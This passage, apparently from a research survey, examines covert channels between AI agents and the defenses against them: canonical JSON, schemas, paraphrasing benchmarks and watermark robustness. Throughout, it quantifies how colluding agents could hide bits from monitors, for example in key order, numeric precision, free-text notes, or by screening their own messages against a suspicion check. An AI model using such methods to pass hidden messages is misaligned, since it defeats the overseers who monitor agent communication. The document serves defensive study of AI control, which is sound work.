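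Handley and colleagues recommend normalizing everything that can be normalized correctly, even without a known attack, because this may block an attack that nobody has thought of. However, they consider covert channels outside the normalizer's scope. They write that a normalizer can do little to stop hidden communication between two computers if both are compromised, and two colluding agents are in the same position.

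A warden can also limit hidden messages in a field that has to keep its meaning. Packets in IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, can list routers to visit on the way, and a sender can hide a message by filling this list with up to 2,048 bytes of invented addresses. *Analyzing Network-Aware Active Wardens in IPv6*, a later paper by Lewandowski, Lucena and Chapin, describes a warden that checks the addresses against the specification and a map of the network. Checking the format alone exposes at least 87.5% of randomly invented addresses. A sender who knows the network can still hide a message in the order of real routers, but each 128-bit address then carries only log₂ *r* bits, where *r* is the number of routers available. A network with 16 routers allows 4 bits per address.

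The checks added at most 3.3% to the packets' round-trip time in a small test network. But this warden covered only two of the 22 covert channels then known in IPv6, and each of the others would need its own rule.

### Canonical JSON and XML

Agents often exchange data in JSON, a text format that pairs names, called keys, with values. These two reports mean the same thing:

```
{"finished": "02:00", "errors": 0}
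{"errors":0.0,"finished":"02:0\u0030"}
```

The second report has its keys in a different order, omits the spaces, writes zero as 0.0 and replaces one character with an escape, a code that stands for it. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define, turns both into `{"errors":0,"finished":"02:00"}`. It does so with four rules:

- Remove all spaces and line breaks outside the text values.
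- Write each character directly unless JSON requires an escape, and then use one fixed escape.
- Write each number in one fixed way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002.
- Sort the keys of every object, including objects inside other objects.

The scheme also forbids duplicate keys within an object. JSON parsers differ in which duplicate they keep, so a monitor could read one value while the receiver acts on the other. Handley and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity in packets.

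A sender can hide information in key order alone. Ten keys have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so a sender who can choose freely among them can convey log₂(3,628,800), or about 21.8 bits. Twenty keys allow about 61.1 bits. Sorting the keys leaves only one possible order, so the order can no longer carry hidden information.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) tested canonicalization with a working sender and receiver, using 20 trials for each hiding method. Metere works for the software company Enclawed. With canonicalization on, the receiver did no better than chance at reading the message hidden in the key order and recovered zero bits. Since sorting the keys guarantees this result, the test mainly confirms that the software sorts correctly.

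The World Wide Web Consortium has a similar standard, Canonical XML, for XML, a format that marks up data with named tags. It sorts the attributes inside each tag, puts their values in double quotes, removes surplus spaces within tags and writes empty elements in one fixed way. But it keeps the spaces and line breaks between elements, because in some XML documents they are part of the text. It can also keep comments. A defender therefore needs extra rules, based on the type of document, to remove indentation and comments.

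Both standards exist mainly for digital signatures. A program signs the canonical version of a message so that the signature can still be checked if the formatting changes on the way, but it may send the original. An operator whose agents already use canonical JSON for signing may therefore have no protection against hidden messages. For the defense to work, the rewriter has to deliver the canonical version itself, which Rundgren and colleagues allow. This version is less pleasant for people to read, because everything is on one line and an address record lists the street and city before the name.

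Signatures limit what else the rewriter can change. A signature computed on the canonical version stays valid if the rewriter sorts the keys, but not if it rounds a number. The simplest solution is for the rewriter to sign the message after making all its changes. This also prevents the sender from hiding a message in the signature, as Simmons's prisoners did with their authentication data.

### What survives canonicalization

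Canonicalization fixes how a message expresses its values, but the sender still chooses the values and can hide data in them. The JSON scheme uses double-precision numbers, and there are 2⁵² of these from 0.5 up to 1. If an agent reports its confidence as a number in that range and nobody checks the later digits, the score can carry 52 hidden bits. A version 4 UUID, a common type of random identifier, contains 122 random bits, which the sender can replace with an encrypted payload that looks just as random.

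The scheme leaves lists in their original order because the order may matter, as it does for the steps of a plan. If the order doesn't matter, as in a list of ten files that an agent has checked, it can carry the same 21.8 bits as the order of ten unsorted keys. Each optional field can carry up to one more bit, because the sender can choose whether to include it.

Text values also stay exactly as the sender wrote them, so the rewriter has to apply Unicode normalization separately, before it sorts the keys. Some text values contain numbers or dates. Rundgren and colleagues require senders to put very long numbers in text values, because double precision cannot represent them all exactly. Otherwise, canonicalization could turn two different 19-digit account numbers into the same number. But in a text value, "055" and "55" stay distinct, as do times with and without ".000" at the end. The standard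 forbids changing them because that would break signatures. A defender instead needs to parse each date or number according to its type and write it in one fixed form.

### Schemas and short value lists

A schema, which is a machine-readable description of the fields a message must contain and the values each may take, can supply these missing rules. The table applies a schema to an already canonicalized backup report. The figures are upper limits and assume that the monitor can check the file names and the minute when the backup finished.

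| Part of the report | Possible hidden bits | Rule in the schema | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random message identifier | 122 | The rewriter assigns its own | 0 |
| Confidence score from 0.5 to 1 | 52 | One of five grades | 2.3 |
| Finishing time, to the microsecond | 25.8 | Round to the minute | 0 |
| List of ten checked files | 21.8 | Sort by name | 0 |
| Three optional fields | 3 | Make all three compulsory | 0 |
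| Total | about 225 | | 2.3 |

Most of the reduction comes from removing precision and choices the receiver does not need. Only the confidence score still carries information from the sender that the monitor cannot check, and its five grades limit that information to log₂ 5 bits. A schema should also reject any field it does not list, since such a field could contain anything.

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) compared fixed schemas with other defenses on small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A decoder read the agents' messages and tried to infer a hidden state that the agents were trying to signal. Tailor measured how much more often the decoder was right than it would have been by always guessing the most common state.

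| Defense | Decoder's advantage (percentage points) | Tasks completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 62.5% |
| Paraphrasing | 24.1 | 59.7% |
| Fixed schema | 0 | 83.3% |

The schema stopped the decoder and improved the agents' work. That improvement may not carry over to stronger models, which need less help writing complete, well-formed messages. The tasks also had answers that fit into a form.

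The zero in the table means only that the decoder could not read the signals in those tests. By Tailor's reasoning, a sender can still signal even with the schema by choosing among equally acceptable answers, so a choice among four acceptable plans would carry 2 bits. In a separate breakdown of Tailor's results by type of task, the decoder's advantage was about 2 points for summaries but 35 for planning and negotiation, where agents have more acceptable answers to choose from.

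Tailor also ran an automated search for better ways to signal. After the defenses closed the formatting channels, the search shifted to the choice between plans and the details of tool calls. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) describes the same problem in network security, where covert channels adjust automatically to get past fixed filters, and proposes wardens that also adapt. An operator who closes one channel therefore still needs to monitor the others.

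*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for AI agents, lists channels outside the message's fields, including its length, its timing and the decision whether to send it. The design pads structured outputs to fixed sizes and releases outside requests at fixed intervals. It aims to make the remaining channels small and easy to monitor, not to eliminate them. Metere also concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by sending a message or staying silent.

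### What agents can no longer say

Every rule in a schema also restricts honest agents. If a backup agent can report only "succeeded", "partly succeeded" or "failed", it cannot warn that the backup succeeded but the disk is nearly full. Rounding times to the minute is harmless in a daily report, but it can stop an agent from working out which of two errors came first. The schema's designer has to predict what the receiver will need, which is difficult because agents are often most useful in situations that nobody foresaw.

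Adding a free-text field for notes to fix this can undo most of the protection. Metere counts a string of *n* characters in base64, a common way to write binary data as text, as up to 6*n* bits. A 200-character note could therefore hold 1,200 bits, more than five times the total for the backup report before the schema. Ordinary prose carries fewer bits per character, but it would look less suspicious to the monitor than a long base64 string.

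*AgenticOS* reserves fixed schemas, value lists and templates for highly sensitive work, which is a sensible compromise. An operator can also review the notes that agents write and add a field or permitted value for any warning that recurs. For example, "disk nearly full" can become a yes-or-no field, which carries at most one bit, so fewer messages need a note. A rewriter still has to paraphrase the remaining notes because they are in ordinary language.

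## The 2023 paraphrasing benchmark and its figure of three bits per kilobyte

No standard lists what a paraphraser will change, so its effect has to be measured. In October 2023, Roger and Greenblatt published a method for doing this and reported that paraphrasing kept hidden information below about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. A kilobyte is roughly 1,000 characters of English, or 170 words. The method is still useful, but the figure is out of date because newer models have long since overtaken the ones they used, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

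### The four-step test

Each run of the test has four steps:

1. Encode: a sender answers a user's question and hides a random string of bits in the answer.
2. Paraphrase: a defender rewrites the answer, trying to destroy the hidden bits and keep the useful content.
3. Decode: a receiver who knows the code tries to read the bits from the rewritten answer.
4. Score: a judge rates the answer before and after rewriting.

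Without the last step, either side could win trivially. The sender could hide a lot in a bad answer, even though training would weed out a model that gave such answers, and the defender could remove every hidden bit by deleting the text.

Roger and Greenblatt wrote senders and receivers as programs that could call a language model any number of times. They did not train models to hide messages, because training is expensive and might miss strategies that later models would find. If the programs hide information at least as well as a model could by itself, the amount that gets past the paraphraser is an upper limit on what the model could get past it. Much of the later argument about the benchmark concerns whether they do.

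The six hiding schemes fall into three families. Two adapted watermarking methods, which slightly shift the probabilities of the words a model chooses. Two tied the payload to the way the answer opened. In the last two, the sending model was given a payload to work into the answer as best it could. The four schemes that used only prompts carried payloads of 4 to 30 bits and ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4. The watermarks needed direct access to word probabilities, so they ran on a small Llama 2 model.

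The test used 256 instructions from AlpacaEval, a varied collection with many open-ended tasks, and 254 multiple-choice mathematics problems from AQUA-RAT. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer from an older model, and the score was the share of comparisons that the tested answer won. (The paper gives two accounts of which model wrote the mathematics references, but this doesn't affect a comparison before and after paraphrasing.) On the mathematics problems, GPT-4 ignored whether the final answer was right, since a paraphraser can easily copy a single-letter answer, and rated only how good the working looked.

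### A weak paraphraser that moves second

GPT-3.5-Turbo did the paraphrasing using one of two prompts. The plain prompt was an instruction to change the format and phrasing but keep all the information. The context-aware prompt also included the user's question and an instruction to keep only what was relevant to answering it.

The difference matters when the payload is hidden in a detail that nobody asked for. Suppose the backup agent adds a remark about the weather to its report. A plain paraphraser rewords the remark but keeps its meaning and anything that meaning encodes. A context-aware paraphraser, given the question of whether the backup worked, can drop the remark. In a system of agents, the operator would therefore have to give the paraphraser the receiver's task as well as the message.

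The paraphraser also has to be weaker than the sender, because an equally capable one might recognize the payload and, if it had the same aims, pass it on. A model that cannot read the payload cannot deliberately preserve it, so the operator only has to trust that the paraphraser is too weak to read it. Roger and Greenblatt expected a weaker paraphraser to reduce quality only slightly, because rewording an answer is often easier than producing one. In their experiments, however, the paraphraser was not always weaker than the sender. GPT-3.5-Turbo was stronger than the Llama 2 model whose watermarked text it rewrote, and in some tests it was both sender and paraphraser.

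*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much reasoning a model can do without writing it in readable text, notes that a weak paraphraser may miss important things, while a copy of the suspect model may collude with the original.

In the benchmark, the defender chooses a paraphraser after the sender's scheme is fixed. Roger and Greenblatt justify this order by arguing that an operator could train the paraphraser after freezing the sender's weights. They therefore left out schemes that exploit one paraphraser's weaknesses, such as text that causes it to copy a passage, because training could fix those weaknesses. But they tested a prompted model rather than training a paraphraser, so their results depend on the assumption that someone will fix such weaknesses.

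Schulz (2025) explains in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* that when a paraphraser operates during training, the training rewards whatever gets through it, so the model may learn a code that survives. Mathew, McCarthy and colleagues (2024) found in *Steganography in Large Language Models* that training pressure can produce hidden communication between models that withstands paraphrasing.

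Schulz suggests training without the paraphraser and adding it only at deployment. If the model then performs as well, it was probably not relying on a code. Another option is to train with one paraphraser and deploy a very different one. There is also a case for using a paraphraser during training, because a model whose language drifts into something the paraphraser can't follow will do worse at its task. Retraining agents on records of their own paraphrased messages puts the paraphraser back into training, so the operator may lose the advantage of introducing it only afterward.

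### Bits, quality and cost

To turn the receiver's success rate into bits, Roger and Greenblatt used the capacity formula introduced with the example of the eight openings. For a 6-bit payload that the receiver recovers intact 30% of the time, it gives

C = 6 − 0.3 · log₂(1/0.3) − 0.7 · log₂(63/0.7) ≈ 6 − 0.52 − 4.54 ≈ 0.9 bits.

As in that example, the capacity is lower than the payload's length times the success rate, which here is 30% of 6 bits, or 1.8 bits. The difference never exceeds one bit, so the two values are close for long payloads. Two other ways of estimating capacity gave similar overall results, though one badly underestimated some schemes and the other gave 0.1 bits for random noise.

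Before paraphrasing, some schemes hid several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Afterwards, capacity was almost always below 2 bits per answer. Only the two schemes in which the model found for itself where to hide the message still carried more than 1 bit, and they also lowered answer quality the most. Showing the paraphraser the question made the defense considerably more effective, especially against messages hidden in irrelevant details.

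Paraphrasing also lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the open-ended instructions by 8%, even when they were hiding nothing. On mathematics, the loss was very small compared with the gap between the two models, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the judge did not check the final answers. In one published example about drawing cards, the original working ended with the false step 1/52 × 1/4 = 1/20. The paraphrase corrected the product to 1/208, but neither number answers the question correctly. An agent that received the paraphrase could not tell that the sender had written a different number.

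A paraphraser that sees the question might ignore the original answer and write its own. To check for this, Roger and Greenblatt compared context-aware paraphrasing with four cruder ways of stripping information from GPT-4's mathematics answers, including keeping only the final answer and having GPT-3.5 write new working with the final answer as a hint. The paraphrases beat all four and kept almost all of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, so they carried over the stronger model's ideas.

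At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 paraphrase GPT-4's output added 5% to the cost of running the model. It also added 50% to the delay, because GPT-3.5 was only twice as fast as GPT-4. Roger and Greenblatt expected the loss of quality to be negligible in areas where a model is valued for its insights, such as programming, planning or medicine, and noticeable where the exact wording matters, such as poetry or editing.

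The low cost depends on using a cheaper model and on paraphrasing whole answers. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* warns that frequent paraphrasing within a reasoning trace would probably make a model much more expensive to run. A model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and changing that text makes them useless. Messages between agents should mostly avoid this problem, since the receiver has to process an incoming message from the beginning anyway.

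### Why occasional successes matter

A paraphraser can't always tell whether an unfamiliar name or code in an answer is a fact or a payload, and it does harm if it changes a fact. Roger and Greenblatt found that such cases favor the sender. Suppose an answer hides *n* bits, and the receiver and the paraphraser each notice the hidden text a fraction *q* of the time, independently of each other. The payload gets through when the receiver notices it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the capacity is roughly

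*nq*(1 − *q*).

With a 30-bit payload and a *q* of 0.9, the capacity is 30 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 2.7 bits per answer, even though the paraphraser catches nine payloads out of ten. At a *q* of 0.5, it is 7.5 bits. Doubling the payload doubles the capacity, so the capacity can be large despite a high catch rate if a single answer can hold a large payload.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Models with similar training probably detect many of the same things, and if the paraphraser detected everything that the receiver could, nothing would get through. The defender therefore gains more from a paraphraser that detects what the receiver detects than from one that is good on average.

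Roger and Greenblatt also tried penalizing answers that looked suspicious. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated each answer's suspiciousness from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.5 counted against the sender. This ruled out the blatant schemes. But a sender can run the same check and give an honest answer whenever one with a hidden message would fail. A sender that did this still got an average of 2 bits through the paraphraser, with no penalty for suspicion and only a small loss of quality.

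An average of 2 bits can describe very different leaks. The capacity formula gives 2.0 bits for a 30-bit payload that arrives intact in 8% of answers. Most answers leak nothing, but about one in twelve leaks an entire six-character code. An operator worried about Schroeder de Witt's strategic sender should care more about the 8% success rate than the 2-bit average.

### How far the headline figure holds

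The paper's abstract says that paraphrasing, under the right conditions, kept "even the best encoding schemes we built" to 3 bits per kilobyte. The conclusion goes further, saying that with context-aware paraphrasing and penalties for abnormal text, it would be very difficult for language models to exceed that figure. The experiments support the first claim, but they produced averages for only six schemes, and a seventh might do better. The text had plenty of unused capacity for hidden messages, since an average Llama 2 answer had an entropy of 783 bits on the open-ended instructions and 521 on the mathematics problems.

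The figure also depends on the length of the answers, because Roger and Greenblatt measured bits per answer and then converted to bits per kilobyte. GPT-3.5's mathematics answers averaged 748 bytes, so two bits per answer is 2.7 bits per kilobyte, close to the headline figure of three. Its answers to the open-ended instructions averaged 1,310 bytes, so two bits per answer is only 1.5 bits per kilobyte. If agents exchange notes of 200 characters and each note can still carry two bits, the density is 10 bits per kilobyte, so an operator should count messages as well as kilobytes.

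The samples were also small. A success rate of 8% on 256 answers is about 20 successes, which, given sampling error, is consistent with any true capacity between about 1 and 3 bits.

A test of this kind measures how much one receiver recovers, which may be less than the text contains. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, had three models hide messages in 7,200 texts, without any paraphrasing, and used a program to check independently whether each message was present. In 168 cases, the receiving model missed a message that was there. When different models received the same 158 texts, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only one. In the 2023 benchmark, this problem mainly affects the two schemes that used a language model for decoding, which were also the two that got the most information through the paraphrasing. A better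 decoder might have recovered more from the same paraphrases.

Roger and Greenblatt gave reasons why their estimate could be too high. Their programs could run long computations that a model can't easily do while writing. The sender and receiver agreed on the scheme, and on any secret key, in advance. People can also spend hundreds of hours refining a scheme, and AI developers can keep the most useful results out of the training data. Even a simple code could be hard for a model of that time. In their own demonstration with the 18 opening sentences, GPT-3.5-Turbo did not learn to use the code accurately in two of six training runs, despite 2,000 worked examples.

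Newer evidence supports this argument only in part. *NEST* (2026) tested 28 models and found that they could not yet sustain hidden reasoning on complex mathematics, but Claude Opus 4.5 reached 92% accuracy on a simplified counting task. *StegoBench* tested which of 18 known schemes a model can learn through training, a question Roger and Greenblatt had left open. Training worked for the schemes that rely on local word choices. Passing along a short payload may be easier than reasoning in secret, so failure at hidden mathematics is only weak evidence that models cannot send hidden messages.

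The estimate could also be too low. Advanced models trained at length with reinforcement learning might exploit irregularities of language that no human designer would think of. The gap between the best model in use and the best model too weak to hide messages may also grow. GPT-3.5 could follow most of what GPT-4 wrote, but a trusted paraphraser several generations behind the sender might have to choose between copying difficult passages and distorting their meaning.

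Roger and Greenblatt divide these failures into limits of understanding and limits of generation. A limit of understanding occurs when the paraphraser cannot tell whether a change is safe. For example, the order of two function calls in a computer program may be arbitrary or essential, and only someone who knows the whole program can tell which. The paraphraser may suspect that the order encodes a hidden message and still have to leave it unchanged.

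A paraphraser reaches a limit of generation when it can identify what to replace but can't produce a substitute. If a strong model illustrates an abstract idea with an unusual example, a weak paraphraser may be unable to write an equally good explanation using a different example. In a more extreme case, it may detect that the choice of a large prime number in cryptographic code could carry a payload, but be unable to find another.

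They propose penalizing senders for text that is hard to paraphrase. A judge could mark down an unusual example where a standard one exists, or a prime that doesn't come from a common library, and coding rules could reduce the number of optional choices. Like a schema, this also takes options away from honest agents. It leaves open what to do when the choice is the content, such as which story to write. *Hand and Brain*, a later study of models trained to hide payloads in such choices, found that in every case it could measure, paraphrasing failed to remove the payloads.

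### Tests with newer paraphrasers

Later experiments have used newer models, but with different schemes and measures. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026), the closest to the original, applied the same capacity formula to Claude Sonnet 4. Each sentence encoded one of eight values, or 3 bits, through the associations of its words. The receiver read 95.7% of sentences correctly before paraphrasing and 54.8% afterwards, while guessing would get 12.5% right.

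Shportko reports a fall from about 39 to about 14 bits per kilobyte. However, the calculation combines a success rate for single sentences with a number of bits for a whole kilobyte, and the formula is valid only if both refer to the same message. Applied to one sentence at a time, the formula gives a fall from 2.6 bits to 0.74. At ten sentences per kilobyte, about 7 bits would remain, more than twice the 2023 figure of three bits.

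The paraphraser removed most of the payload but left more of it than Roger and Greenblatt had found. Several differences could account for this. A single family of models did the encoding, decoding and paraphrasing, so the paraphraser was not a weaker, unrelated model. The payload was also spread over every sentence, and it partly depended on meaning, which a paraphraser tries to preserve.

Anwar and colleagues tested how much the paraphraser's instructions matter. They trained a 2025 model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to write and read summaries of loan applications that contained a one-bit signal, and then had the original version of the model paraphrase 1,000 summaries for each of six signals. They tried a mild prompt to keep the structure and all the details, and an aggressive one to disrupt every possible hiding place, including formatting, word choice and sentence structure. Before paraphrasing,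 the receiver read the bit correctly every time. The table shows how often it did so afterwards, with the capacity that the 2023 formula gives for a one-bit payload.

| Where the signal was | Accuracy, mild prompt | Bits left | Accuracy, aggressive prompt | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first signal | 100% | 1.00 | 61% | 0.04 |
| Formatting, second signal | 96% | 0.76 | 74% | 0.17 |
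| Wording, first signal | 84% | 0.37 | 38% | 0.04 |
| Wording, second signal | 50% | 0 | 52% | 0 |
| Meaning, first signal | 100% | 1.00 | 95% | 0.71 |
| Meaning, second signal | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

The mild prompt fully removed only one of the six signals. It did poorly on formatting partly because it included an instruction to preserve structure, whereas both prompts in the 2023 benchmark included an instruction to change the format. The middling accuracies also indicate capacity only roughly, because a receiver could get about 70% of the decisions right from the applicant's finances alone.

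These results are consistent with a limit of 2 bits per answer, because each signal carried only one bit. But a sender might reach or exceed that limit by combining signals. If one summary could carry all six without interference, about 4 bits would survive the mild prompt and about 2 would survive the aggressive one. Anwar and colleagues did not test combinations. They also planted the signals by training on examples, and signals that arise on their own may be noisier and easier to remove.

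The aggressive prompt changed the content far more often than the mild one. The same model compared 100 pairs of summaries for each signal and found altered content in 12% to 24% of the aggressive paraphrases, depending on the signal, and in about 3% of the mild ones overall. For example, "12 years" became "a decade and a half", and one applicant's annual expenses became monthly expenses with the same figure.

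The errors also biased decisions toward acceptance. One test used summaries with nothing hidden in them and a model that had learned to make loan decisions. After aggressive paraphrasing, the model's rate of correct rejections fell from 67% to 59%, while its rate of correct acceptances rose from 71% to 74%. The paraphrasing had replaced some of the high expenses and negative cash flows that justified rejection with vague wording. Overall accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points, so an operator who monitored only that number could miss the bias.

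Anwar and colleagues also trained a paraphraser, which the 2023 benchmark paper had left for later work. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on reasoning traces in which another model used a few codewords to track coin flips. Training rewarded the paraphraser for narrowing the steganographic gap and penalized it if the receiver's answer changed. The trained paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap, and the receiver kept almost all of its advantage from reading the trace.

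This paraphraser made the hidden content usable to the monitor, which suits an operator who wants to see what agents are telling each other, but it didn't stop the information from reaching the receiver. Training it also required a receiver that knew the code and a task on which the code made a measurable difference, and an operator facing an unknown code may have neither.

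## Watermarks after paraphrasing

Many research groups design watermarks for machine-written text and test whether they survive paraphrasing. Their results are the largest public body of evidence on which hidden signals survive it.

A watermark usually has to convey only one bit, whether a text came from a particular model, and it can spread that bit over hundreds of words. A covert message between agents usually needs several bits, so a watermark's survival rate overstates how much of a longer message would survive. However, designers set a watermark detector's threshold high because a false alarm can lead to a false accusation, while a covert receiver might act on weaker evidence.

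### A keyed split of the vocabulary

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced the standard word-level watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token at a time and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Before each choice, a program uses a secret key and the preceding token to pick a random-looking part of the vocabulary, the green list, and makes the tokens on it slightly more likely. The text still reads normally because several words would often work equally well. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without access to the model.

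If the green list holds a fraction γ of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of *T* tokens should contain about γ*T* green ones. For a text with *G* green tokens, the detector computes

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*T*),

which is the surplus of green tokens measured in standard deviations. An unmarked text reaches a *z* of 4 by chance about once in 30,000 times.

A paraphraser works without the watermark key, so the words it adds are green only as often as expected by chance. Changing a word also changes the green list for the next one, so even an unchanged word can stop being green. The signal survives mainly where the paraphraser copies several tokens in a row, as it does with names, technical terms and stock phrases.

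### How weak signals add up

Ameen, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured in *Chainwash* how much of a green-list watermark remains after paraphrasing. They put a variant of this watermark into 1,605 texts of about 300 tokens each. Four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters then rewrote every text up to five times in each of five styles. The green list held 25% of the vocabulary. On average, 37.4% of the tokens were green before rewriting and 28.2% after one rewrite.

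A surplus of 3.2 percentage points is too small to detect in a short message. In 200 tokens, chance would produce an average of 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. The rewritten text would have about 56, for a *z* of 1.0, and about 15% of unmarked texts would score at least as high. In 3,000 tokens, chance would produce an average of 750, with a standard deviation of 23.7. The rewritten text would have 846, for a *z* of 4.05, which about one in 40,000 unmarked texts would reach.

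The share of green tokens is the same in both cases. But the surplus grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the chance variation grows only with the square root of the length, so *z* also grows with the square root. The 3,000 tokens could also come from fifteen messages of 200 tokens each, if the sender repeated the same signal and the receiver added up the counts.

The same figures give a rough estimate of capacity. Suppose the sender conveys a number by choosing one of many keys, and the receiver tries them all. If a share *g* of the tokens is green under the right key, each token supplies on average

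*g* · log₂(*g*/γ) + (1 − *g*) · log₂((1 − *g*)/(1 − γ)) bits

about which key it was. The table applies both formulas to the averages that Ameen and colleagues measured.

| Number of rewrites | Green tokens | Tokens needed for *z* = 4 | Bits in 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.4% | 195 | 16 |
| 1 | 28.2% | 2,930 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 26.9% | 8,310 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 26.7% | 10,400 | 0.3 |

One rewrite leaves about one bit per kilobyte, less than the three that Roger and Greenblatt reported for their best schemes. The estimate assumes ideal coding, which works only over long stretches of text. It also treats every text as average, but some texts keep much more of the signal than others, which would raise the true figure.

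### Paraphrasers from 2023 to 2026

The first strong evidence that watermarks can fail after paraphrasing came from Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They built DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model that paraphrases whole paragraphs and lets the user control how much the vocabulary and the order of the content change. Its paraphrases evaded a watermark detector and several programs that look for signs of machine writing. One of these programs, DetectGPT, caught 70.3% of machine-written texts before paraphrasing and 4.6% after, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

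Krishna and colleagues proposed that AI companies store everything their models write and search the collection for texts with a similar meaning. With 15 million stored texts, this search caught 80% to 97% of DIPPER's paraphrases, because they kept the meaning of the originals.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, argued that researchers should measure how much text a detector needs, not just whether it succeeds at one length. They used AUC, which measures how well a detector separates watermarked from unmarked texts (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). After GPT-3.5 or DIPPER paraphrased the watermarked texts, the AUC was above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600.

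People removed more of the watermark than the models did. Fourteen graduate students rewrote watermarked passages by hand, and those who did best received gift certificates. The detector still found the watermark in their versions after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

Newer studies have tested repeated rewriting. In *Chainwash*, the first rewrite removed 74% of the surplus green tokens, and four more raised this to 86%. A second rewrite takes as much work as the first but removes far less. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught 87.9% of the original texts, between 14% and 41% after one rewrite, depending on the model and style, and somewhat over 10% on average after five. Each rewrite also moves the text further from what the sender wrote. A standard measure of similarity in meaning fell from above 0.92 after one rewrite to about 0.86 after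 five.

These watermarks need a program that adjusts the model's word probabilities, and an agent normally can't adjust its own. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a case closer to an agent's, in which Qwen3-14B is trained to write watermarked text when a prompt contains the instructions. Detection AUCs for three kinds of watermark were at least 0.99 before rewriting and between 0.80 and 0.87 after three rounds of paraphrasing. Summarizing the text and expanding it again did more damage than paraphrasing to two of the three, and lowered one AUC to 0.60. A summary discards many of the sender's choices, and the expansion can't restore them.

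The evidence on whether translation removes watermarks is mixed. *Signature vs. Substance* (2025) found that translating a text into another language and back weakened watermarks more than paraphrasing did, and reduced detection of Kirchenbauer's watermark to an AUC of 0.52, close to guessing. In the tests with Qwen3-14B, however, translating into French and back weakened the watermarks less than a single paraphrase did, leaving AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98. A translator that stays close to the text may restore many of the original words.

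*ChainMark* (2026) relates the loss to how many tokens change. It tested 300 marked texts by translating them through French, German, Russian and Chinese. When translation changed a share *d* of the tokens, at least about (1 − *d*)² of the original *z* remained, so changing 29% of the tokens left at least about half. In a separate test with a looser version of the watermark, about a quarter of the original *z* remained after a round trip through Chinese. Because *z* grows with the square root of length, a receiver would need about sixteen times as much text to recover the original *z*.

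As in the 2023 benchmark, the result also depends on how good the receiver is. A paraphraser changes some passages heavily and others hardly, but the usual *z* averages over the whole text. Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026), in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, trained a detector to analyze short stretches separately. It also paraphrases the text further to test which patterns persist. On 1,500-token texts, the ordinary score had an AUC of 0.74 after one paraphrase and 0.67 after eight, compared with 0.96 and 0.91 for the new detector.

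Part of this gain may not come from the watermark. Mansouri and colleagues compared marked machine text with human writing, so the detector could have learned other differences between the two. A covert receiver, by contrast, would have to tell two machine-written texts apart.

### Watermarks in the meaning of sentences

Some designers avoid the weakness of word-level marks by putting the signal in each sentence's meaning. A program converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A secret key determines which regions of the possible embeddings are green. The model drafts dozens of candidates for the next sentence, and the program keeps one whose embedding falls in a green region. A faithful paraphrase has nearly the same embedding, so it usually stays in the same region. An embedding reflects a sentence's topic as well as its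 exact claim, so choosing sentences this way can change what the text is about.

An early scheme, SemStamp, uses each sentence to determine the green region for the next one. The scheme fails when a paraphraser splits or merges sentences, because the detector then checks the wrong region. In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 texts and found that the number of sentences changed in most of them. At a false alarm rate of 5%, SemStamp's detection rate fell from 91% to 22%.

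Li and colleagues instead give each sentence eight bits from a fixed secret sequence. Their detector tries joining and splitting sentences, then looks for the best alignment with the sequence. After GPT-3.5 paraphrased the texts, the detector recognized the watermark in 60% of one set and 36% of another, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

*SAMark* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removes the dependence on sentence order by using the same green region for every sentence in a text. It also compares several watermarks under the same, more recent paraphraser, GPT-4.1-mini. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate for texts that Mistral-Small (24 billion parameters) wrote from a set of book passages. The prompt for the strict rewrite included an instruction to avoid the original's words and phrases. The last column gives the information that one message would carry after a strict rewrite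 if the sender marked half of its messages and the receiver learned only whether each was marked.

| Watermark | Level | No rewrite | Plain rewrite | Strict rewrite | Translation and back | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID (Google) | Wording | 99.8% | 23.8% | 10.4% | 12.6% | 0.03 |
| Kirchenbauer | Wording | 100% | 64.0% | 34.4% | 54.4% | 0.17 |
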